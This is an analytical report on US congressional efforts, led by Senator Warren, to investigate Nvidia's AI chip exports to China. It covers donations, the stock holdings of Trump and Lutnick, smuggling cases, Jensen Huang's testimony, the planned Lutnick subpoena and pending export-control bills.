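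At the hearing on 3 December 2026, Warren asked why Lutnick and the administration had not stopped chips from reaching China, and whether money was the reason. She said Huang had given $1 million for Trump's inauguration and paid another $1 million for a dinner with him at Mar-a-Lago, the president's Florida club. She also said Nvidia had pledged $25 million to the ballroom Trump is building at the White House. In the text YubaNet published, she states the gifts as facts but only asks whether they influenced chip policy.

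Her statement gives no source for the payments. The dinner payment is the least certain, because guests at fundraising dinners do not always pay the advertised price. The dates also do not fit a simple purchase. The dinner took place in early April 2025, around the time of reports that Commerce had paused its plan to restrict the H20, but the administration imposed the restriction later that month. If Huang paid for a reprieve, it lasted only days, and Trump did not agree to license the chip until the summer.

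Huang's access to the president is much better documented. *How Lutnick Gave Nvidia's CEO a Direct Line to Trump* (Moore, 2026) reports that Lutnick promised Huang "really easy access to the president." The first H20 licences came two days after Huang met Trump in August 2025. Warren said that Huang got his job back in November 2026 because Trump had intervened with Nvidia's board. Trump confirmed this, telling CNBC, "I convinced them. I made the deal."

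None of this shows that the donations produced the access. Huang runs one of the world's most valuable companies, Lutnick liked him, and the administration had its own arguments for selling the chips. Asked about the August deal, Nvidia said it follows the rules the government sets, but by Trump's account Huang helped set them by bargaining over the rate. The clearest exchange of money for a decision is therefore the 15% deal, which Trump described in public and which would have paid the Treasury rather than Trump's own causes.

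### Trump's shares and Cantor Fitzgerald's

Warren also said that members of the administration had "made money off Nvidia's sales to China." Trump's disclosures show that he owns Nvidia stock, but they give ranges rather than exact amounts. He owned at least $12 million of it at the end of 2025, according to *Trump owned at least $12 million in Nvidia stock* (2026), an ABC News report republished by the radio station KJLH. EconoTimes' *Disclosure Review Suggests Trump Held Up to $62 Million in Nvidia Stock* (2026) cites a Washington Post estimate that he held between $13 million and $62 million by the end of August 2026, up from between $615,000 and $1.3 million at the end of 2024. That is at least a tenfold increase, far more than the rise in Nvidia's share price, so his accounts must have bought many more shares.

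The White House says that outside institutions manage the accounts, using computer models that copy stock indexes, and that neither Trump nor his family can influence the trades. Nvidia is so large that any fund copying the American market would own a lot of it. If the White House is right, the suspicion that Trump chose to buy Nvidia shares before helping the company would be unfounded. He would still have a conflict of interest, because he can see from his own disclosures that he gains when the shares rise.

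Richard Painter, the chief White House ethics lawyer under George W. Bush, distinguished the same two concerns in comments to Newsweek: that a president might pursue policies that raise the value of his shares, and that someone might trade on inside government information. Mollman (2026), in *Trump Discloses Hundreds of Stock Trades, Including Nvidia, SpaceX*, notes that the disclosures do not show that Trump directed any trade or profited from a particular decision. The main federal conflict-of-interest law does not apply to the president.

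Trump's gain from the China sales themselves was probably modest. Licensed sales were about 2% of Nvidia's revenue in its best recent quarter. If they had added 2% to the share price, a holding of $13 million to $62 million would have gained $260,000 to $1.24 million. Investors may have valued the hope of a larger Chinese market at more than that 2%.

The case against Lutnick concerns Cantor Fitzgerald, the investment bank he ran before he joined the government, which is now his sons' firm. It held about $1.2 billion of Nvidia stock before his nomination, according to CBS News. Its reported number of Nvidia shares then fell by nearly half between September 2025 and March 2026, according to a CNBC analysis republished in *Lutnick faces questions over Nvidia spy scandal* (Mark, 2026).

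Trump approved the H200 sales in the middle of that period, so the firm was reducing its stake around the time of the decision. It could still have profited from the shares it kept or sold at a higher price. An investment bank may also hold stock for trading or to offset its clients' positions, in which case a rise in the price is not all profit. The conflict-of-interest law covers Lutnick but does not treat an adult son's holdings as his own. Senators can ask him at his expected testimony on 17 December whether he kept any financial interest in the firm and whether he discussed Nvidia with his sons.

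## Congress's attempts to get answers from Huang and Lutnick

On 11 December 2025, three days after Trump approved the H200 sales, Warren called on Huang and Lutnick to testify. Huang testified almost a year later, and Lutnick is due to testify on 17 December 2026. In the meantime, Warren invited Huang to a hearing, demanded licence records from the Commerce Department and asked officials to preserve documents. Recipients could delay or refuse these requests with few consequences, because a ranking member cannot issue a subpoena alone.

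### What Warren could ask for

| Tool | Who can use it | What follows a refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Invitation to testify | The chairman, or the ranking member for some witnesses | No legal penalty |
| Demand for information under ECRA | The chairman or ranking member of a committee that oversees export controls | The act sets no penalty, but the committee can follow up with a subpoena |
| Request to preserve records | Any member of Congress | No penalty for ignoring the letter, but destroying records to obstruct an inquiry can be a crime |
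| Subpoena | The committee, or a chairman it has authorised | A possible vote to hold the person in contempt of Congress |

The ECRA demand is the strongest of these that Warren can use without Republican help. It covers licence applications, approvals, conditions and the evidence behind a decision, according to the Office of Rep. Gregory Meeks. But the act bars members from publishing information that a company submitted in confidence unless the full committee decides that keeping it secret would harm the national interest.

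Republicans have had trouble with these demands too. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *McCaul Again Requests BIS Provide Information Asked for in November* shows that Michael McCaul of Texas, then the committee's ranking member, asked the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) for licence data every three months. By January 2023 he was chairman. In *BIS Oversight Request Renewal*, McCaul (2023) complained that some requests had gone more than a year without an acceptable response, and threatened to compel answers. By March BIS had given him data on licences involving blacklisted Chinese companies. BIS's *Information to Accompany House Foreign Affairs Committee document* (2023) states that it honoured requests from both chairmen and ranking members. McCaul had the same right to information in both jobs, but as chairman he could also credibly threaten a subpoena.

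A subpoena is harder to enforce against Lutnick than against Huang. Contempt of Congress can bring up to a year in prison, but the Justice Department decides whether to prosecute, and it has usually declined when an official withheld information on the president's instructions. The Senate can also ask a court to enforce a subpoena against a private person such as Huang, but the law that allows those lawsuits excludes federal officials who refuse on the government's behalf.

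### Beijing and the invitations to testify

Warren's early letters to Huang warned him about his dealings with China. On 11 July 2025, she and Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican on the banking committee, wrote to Huang before his trip to Beijing. They feared the trip would legitimize companies close to the Chinese military, or that he would discuss "exploitable gaps" in the export controls. They asked him not to meet companies that worked with China's military or intelligence services, were suspected of undermining the controls, or were on the Entity List, a Commerce Department blacklist.

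An Nvidia spokesperson defended the trip but did not address whom Huang would meet. The spokesperson said that "America wins when U.S. technology sets the global standard" and that Chinese developers were creating open-source models and non-military applications, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Senators Ask Nvidia CEO to Uphold US Export Controls During China Trip*. The senators could not force Huang to say whom he would meet, since the Entity List restricts exports to a company but does not forbid meetings with its staff. A few days after the letter, while in Beijing, Huang announced that H20 sales could resume.

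In a December 2025 speech on the Senate floor, Warren called for Huang and Lutnick to testify, though the speech did not oblige either man to do so. Alper (2025), in *Democratic Senator calls on Nvidia CEO to testify on Trump’s greenlight*, reported that she also worried Trump might muzzle the Justice Department, which had just announced a crackdown on smuggled H200s.

On 4 June 2026, Warren (2026) formally invited Huang to a public hearing on AI to be held a week later. He would have had five minutes to present Nvidia's views on export controls and its business in China, followed by questions from senators. Domino Theory reported that Huang replied that he could not attend and offered her a tour of Nvidia's headquarters instead.

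By then Huang had been to China again, during Trump's visit in May. Warren said in the Senate Banking Committee's *Warren Statement on NVIDIA President & CEO Jensen Huang’s Declination to Testify* (2026) that if he could "fly across the world to meet with President Xi Jinping," he could answer questions from Congress. She made the same complaint when he later had a private dinner with Republican senators.

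Huang's refusal of that date proves little, because a week is short notice for the head of a large company. But Warren's staff also asked Nvidia for other dates, and Huang did not testify in public until December. By then the committee's Republican leadership also wanted to hear from him.

### What Commerce handed over

On 22 December 2025, Warren and Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, made their first demand for information about the H200 under the Export Control Reform Act (ECRA). They asked for every licence application involving a Chinese buyer and for notice of each approval within 48 hours. They also wanted a briefing before any approval, including an assessment of the chips' military potential and allies' reactions, according to Reuters' *Lawmakers want US to disclose any approvals of Nvidia H200 China licences*.

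ECRA clearly supports the request for applications and approvals. Its support for the other requests is weaker because it covers information the department has already obtained. It would not oblige officials to write a new military assessment or to brief Congress before they act.

Commerce provided at least part of what lawmakers wanted. In July 2026, Kessler told the House committee that the department had given Congress a confidential list of H200 applications and their status, Shepardson and Freifeld reported. According to Legis1, he also said Commerce had approved about $10 billion in H200 licences. Records the House committee released in November added the buyers' names and the number of chips approved for each.

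There is no public sign that Commerce met the 48-hour deadline or gave the advance briefing. The published figures do not show what conditions each buyer accepted or what the Defense Department advised. Both BIS and the critics who doubt that it reviewed the licences seriously would need those records to prove their case.

Warren used ECRA again in July 2026, over a gap in the rules for foundries, the factories that make chips to other companies' designs. Huawei had used a shell company to order potentially millions of advanced chips from the Taiwanese foundry TSMC. In response, BIS introduced a rule in January 2025 requiring foundries to presume that such chips needed an export licence unless the foundry had checked the customer.

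That presumption applies only where a licence is required. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule had extended the licence requirement worldwide, but the Trump administration announced that it would rescind and not enforce the rule. In the Senate Banking Committee's *Warren Invokes Power Under Statute* (2026), Warren argued that TSMC could therefore again supply an unvetted intermediary in a third country. Her letter to Kessler acknowledged his testimony that supplying a Chinese front company would still break American rules, but that is little protection if the foundry does not know that its customer is a front. The November 2026 rule restored a licence requirement for Malaysia, Singapore and three other countries, which appears to close only part of the gap.

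### Super Micro and Megaspeed

Diversion can happen several steps away from Nvidia, which sells chips to computer makers that build them into servers for data centres and cloud companies. If one of those buyers is acting for a Chinese company, it can send the servers on to China.

In March 2026 the Justice Department charged three people linked to Super Micro Computer, an American server maker, with conspiring to send about $510 million worth of servers with restricted Nvidia chips to China through shell companies and overseas fronts. One of the three was the company's co-founder, Yih-Shyan Liaw. Domino Theory puts the scheme at $2.5 billion.

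In a letter dated 23 March and published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), Warren and Banks asked Lutnick to pause all active licences for advanced Nvidia chips bound for China or for intermediaries in Malaysia, Thailand, Vietnam and Singapore. They wanted BIS to check end users in person before reauthorising any licence. Under their proposal, future buyers in Southeast Asia would have to accept independent audits and would lose their licences if they broke the terms.

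The senators reasoned that if Nvidia could not stop its servers from being smuggled out of Southeast Asia, it could hardly police sales to China. The two problems differ somewhat, because a licence application names the customer that a smuggler would hide. But the conditions on a licensed sale also cover what the customer does after delivery, which Nvidia may know little about. H200s reached ByteDance and Tencent that summer, so Commerce had not imposed a lasting pause.

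Megaspeed, a Singapore-based computing company, is a more awkward case for Nvidia because it was a major customer. It had bought more than $4.8 billion of Nvidia's AI chips since June 2024, according to a letter from Warren and other lawmakers that the Senate Banking Committee (2026) published on 11 November. The lawmakers cited news reports that the Justice Department was investigating whether Megaspeed had diverted chips to China. Commerce reportedly began its own investigation, then transferred it to the Justice Department, where it changed course after Nvidia representatives contacted Commerce officials.

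American intelligence officials also reportedly suspected Alice Huang, a former Megaspeed executive, of working for China's security service. Jensen Huang, who is not related to her, has admitted to an affair with her. He testified that he never gave her confidential information and did not believe she was a spy.

The lawmakers asked Commerce, the State Department and the White House to preserve all records on Megaspeed and on the export of Nvidia's advanced chips to China. These included letters between Kessler and Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, and records of chip counts at data centres in Malaysia, Singapore and Indonesia. The lawmakers asked for written confirmation by 17 November. A preservation request makes it harder for an agency to explain missing documents later, though it does not give Congress the documents.

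### Huang's denials and his testimony

Huang had repeatedly dismissed reports of smuggling. In May 2025, he told reporters, "There's no evidence of any AI chip diversion," and pointed out that one of Nvidia's largest systems weighed nearly two tons. He said customers knew that diversion was not allowed and monitored themselves carefully. That November, he told Bloomberg he had "chased down every single concern."

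Warren and Banks wrote in March 2026 that public reporting had already contradicted the May statement. They cited a Singaporean investigation into chip shipments, a rise of more than 3,000% in Malaysia's chip imports, and Chinese engineers who flew to Malaysia with hard drives. Only the investigation bears directly on smuggling. Malaysia was building many data centres, which could explain much of the rise in imports. Engineers who carry data to Malaysia are using chips outside China, which was generally legal at the time.

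The evidence against the November statement is much stronger. By then the Financial Times had estimated that at least $1 billion of Nvidia chips had reached China in three months, and The New York Times had published an investigation of Megaspeed. On 20 November 2025, the day of the Bloomberg interview, the Justice Department announced arrests for illegal exports of AI technology to China. Warren listed both in a June 2026 letter to Teter and the head of Nvidia's audit committee (Senate Banking Committee, 2026). She asked what evidence Nvidia's directors had seen for the claim of no diversion.

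At the hearing on 3 December 2026, Huang dropped his general denial of smuggling. "I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it," he told Tim Scott, the committee's chairman (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*). He said the smuggling took place further down the supply chain, among companies that were not his customers. In his written testimony, he made a narrower defence, saying he believed Nvidia had not sold restricted chips to any customer it thought was diverting them or would do so.

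Warren accused Huang of lying to the public and to investors, and told him there was "no way" he had not known of the smuggling. She focused on his claim in the Bloomberg interview that he had counted every chip and knew where they had gone. Huang said he had been talking about Megaspeed, which Nvidia had investigated and had not believed was diverting chips. Asked repeatedly for a yes or no, he said, "I made statements that were truthful," according to Boniello (2026), in *‘You Are Under Oath!’ Warren Warns Huang Repeatedly in Heated Exchange*.

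Both accounts could be partly right. Nvidia may have counted all of Megaspeed's chips during an inspection, but a count cannot show where chips go afterwards. Warren said in her opening statement that some of them were now reportedly turning up in a data centre project in Shanghai. If those reports are correct, Huang's assurance was wrong or quickly became outdated, but the reports do not show what he knew when he gave it.

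His emphasis on what Nvidia believed also protects the company less than it seems to. Under the export rules, a company has knowledge of a violation if it is aware of a high probability that one will occur, and officials can infer that awareness if the company deliberately avoided the facts. Nvidia could therefore be liable even if its staff never concluded that Megaspeed was diverting chips. The preserved records matter because Nvidia's internal checks and contacts with Commerce would help show whether it ignored warning signs. According to Hendrix, Scott said at the hearing that he would demand that Nvidia keep its records too.

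Huang presented new safeguards, including a chief compliance officer, a board committee on national security and export controls, and Fleet Intelligence, a technology meant to help locate chips. He admitted that some customers and countries might not accept the technology.

White House spokesperson Matthew Middleton defended the administration the same day, saying it had been "very consistent" that the most advanced chips must go to American innovators and "not Chinese shell companies." The administration has been consistent on Blackwell, which it has not allowed Nvidia to sell to China, but it reversed its policy on the H20 and H200 more than once. A Justice Department official told Mollman and Feldman that the department had no evidence of wrongdoing by Huang or Nvidia.

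Warren doubted that anyone had looked for such evidence. Huang told her he did not recall federal officials questioning him about smuggling and that, to his knowledge, law enforcement had not asked him to preserve or hand over records, according to CBS News' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang faces blistering questions on chip scandal*. A day earlier, EconoTimes' *Lutnick Agrees to Testify Before Senate Banking Committee* (2026) had reported that Nvidia received subpoenas as a witness in criminal smuggling cases and was not their focus. Both accounts can be true if prosecutors approached the company and not Huang himself.

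After the hearing, Warren said Huang had "demonstrably lied to Congress" and that she would ask other committee members to support a criminal referral for perjury, according to Inquisitr's *Warren to begin seeking criminal referral of Jensen Huang for alleged perjury* (2026). A referral would only ask the Justice Department to consider charges. Prosecutors would have to prove that Huang knowingly said something false under oath, so nothing he said in the Bloomberg interview could itself be perjury. The Supreme Court held in *Bronston v. United States* (1973) that a misleading but literally true answer is not perjury, so Huang's qualifiers, such as "in the context of your question," would make a case hard to prove.

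### The subpoena for Lutnick and the pending bills

Lutnick had agreed to appear before the committee but backed out at the start of December. Scott then raised the possibility of a subpoena, according to the Associated Press' *GOP Senate chair floats subpoena after Lutnick backs out of appearance* (2026). After negotiations involving the White House, Lutnick promised on 2 December to testify publicly on 17 December.

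Some Republicans did not trust the promise. At the end of Huang's hearing, Thom Tillis of North Carolina moved to authorise a subpoena in case Lutnick failed to appear. The committee agreed by voice vote, with no audible objections. Scott can now issue the subpoena without another vote, according to Lotz and Pantazi's *Senate panel authorizes Lutnick subpoena if he skips hearing* (2026). Lutnick wrote on X that he would attend.

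Senators are likely to ask Lutnick whether he delayed action against Megaspeed. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has said publicly that his department and others agreed to put the company on a list of national security concerns, but that Commerce "has the pen." Senators may also ask about Nvidia's influence on export rules. Senator Andy Kim said Teter had testified in private that Commerce let him help shape the rules before issuing them, and that he had shared drafts with Chinese companies including Alibaba and ByteDance.

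Warren is expected to chair the committee from January 2027. She could then call hearings herself and, if a majority of members agreed, authorise subpoenas. She and Scott have both said they are open to subpoenaing Nvidia's entire board. The obstacles to enforcing a subpoena against a Cabinet member would remain.

She also wants Congress to change the law. In her opening statement, as published by YubaNet, she said Huang had successfully lobbied to remove chip restrictions from the previous year's defence bill, and that she was working to pass such measures this year. Three bills would tackle different parts of the problem:

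- **The AI Overwatch Act**, which Mast's committee approved in January 2026, would require Commerce to notify Congress before it licensed advanced chips for China and other adversaries. Congress would have 30 days to block the sale by a joint resolution, as it can with major arms sales. The president could veto that resolution, so opponents would usually need two-thirds of both chambers.
- **The Chip Security Act** would require advanced chips to have a way of verifying their location before export, and exporters to report signs of diversion. Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence serves a similar purpose, but customers can currently refuse it.
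- **The MATCH Act** deals with the machines that make chips. It would press allies such as the Netherlands and Japan to match American limits on sales of this equipment to China, and extend American controls to their products if they did not.

The first bill would give Congress routine notice of the decisions that Warren and Meeks had to ask about under ECRA. The second would help investigators trace chips sold to companies like Megaspeed, although a location signal cannot identify a Chinese customer who uses the chips remotely. The MATCH Act would have little effect on Nvidia's sales, but it could slow Huawei's efforts to replace American chips. Any of the three bills that Congress does not pass before its term ends in early January 2027 will have to be reintroduced in the next Congress.
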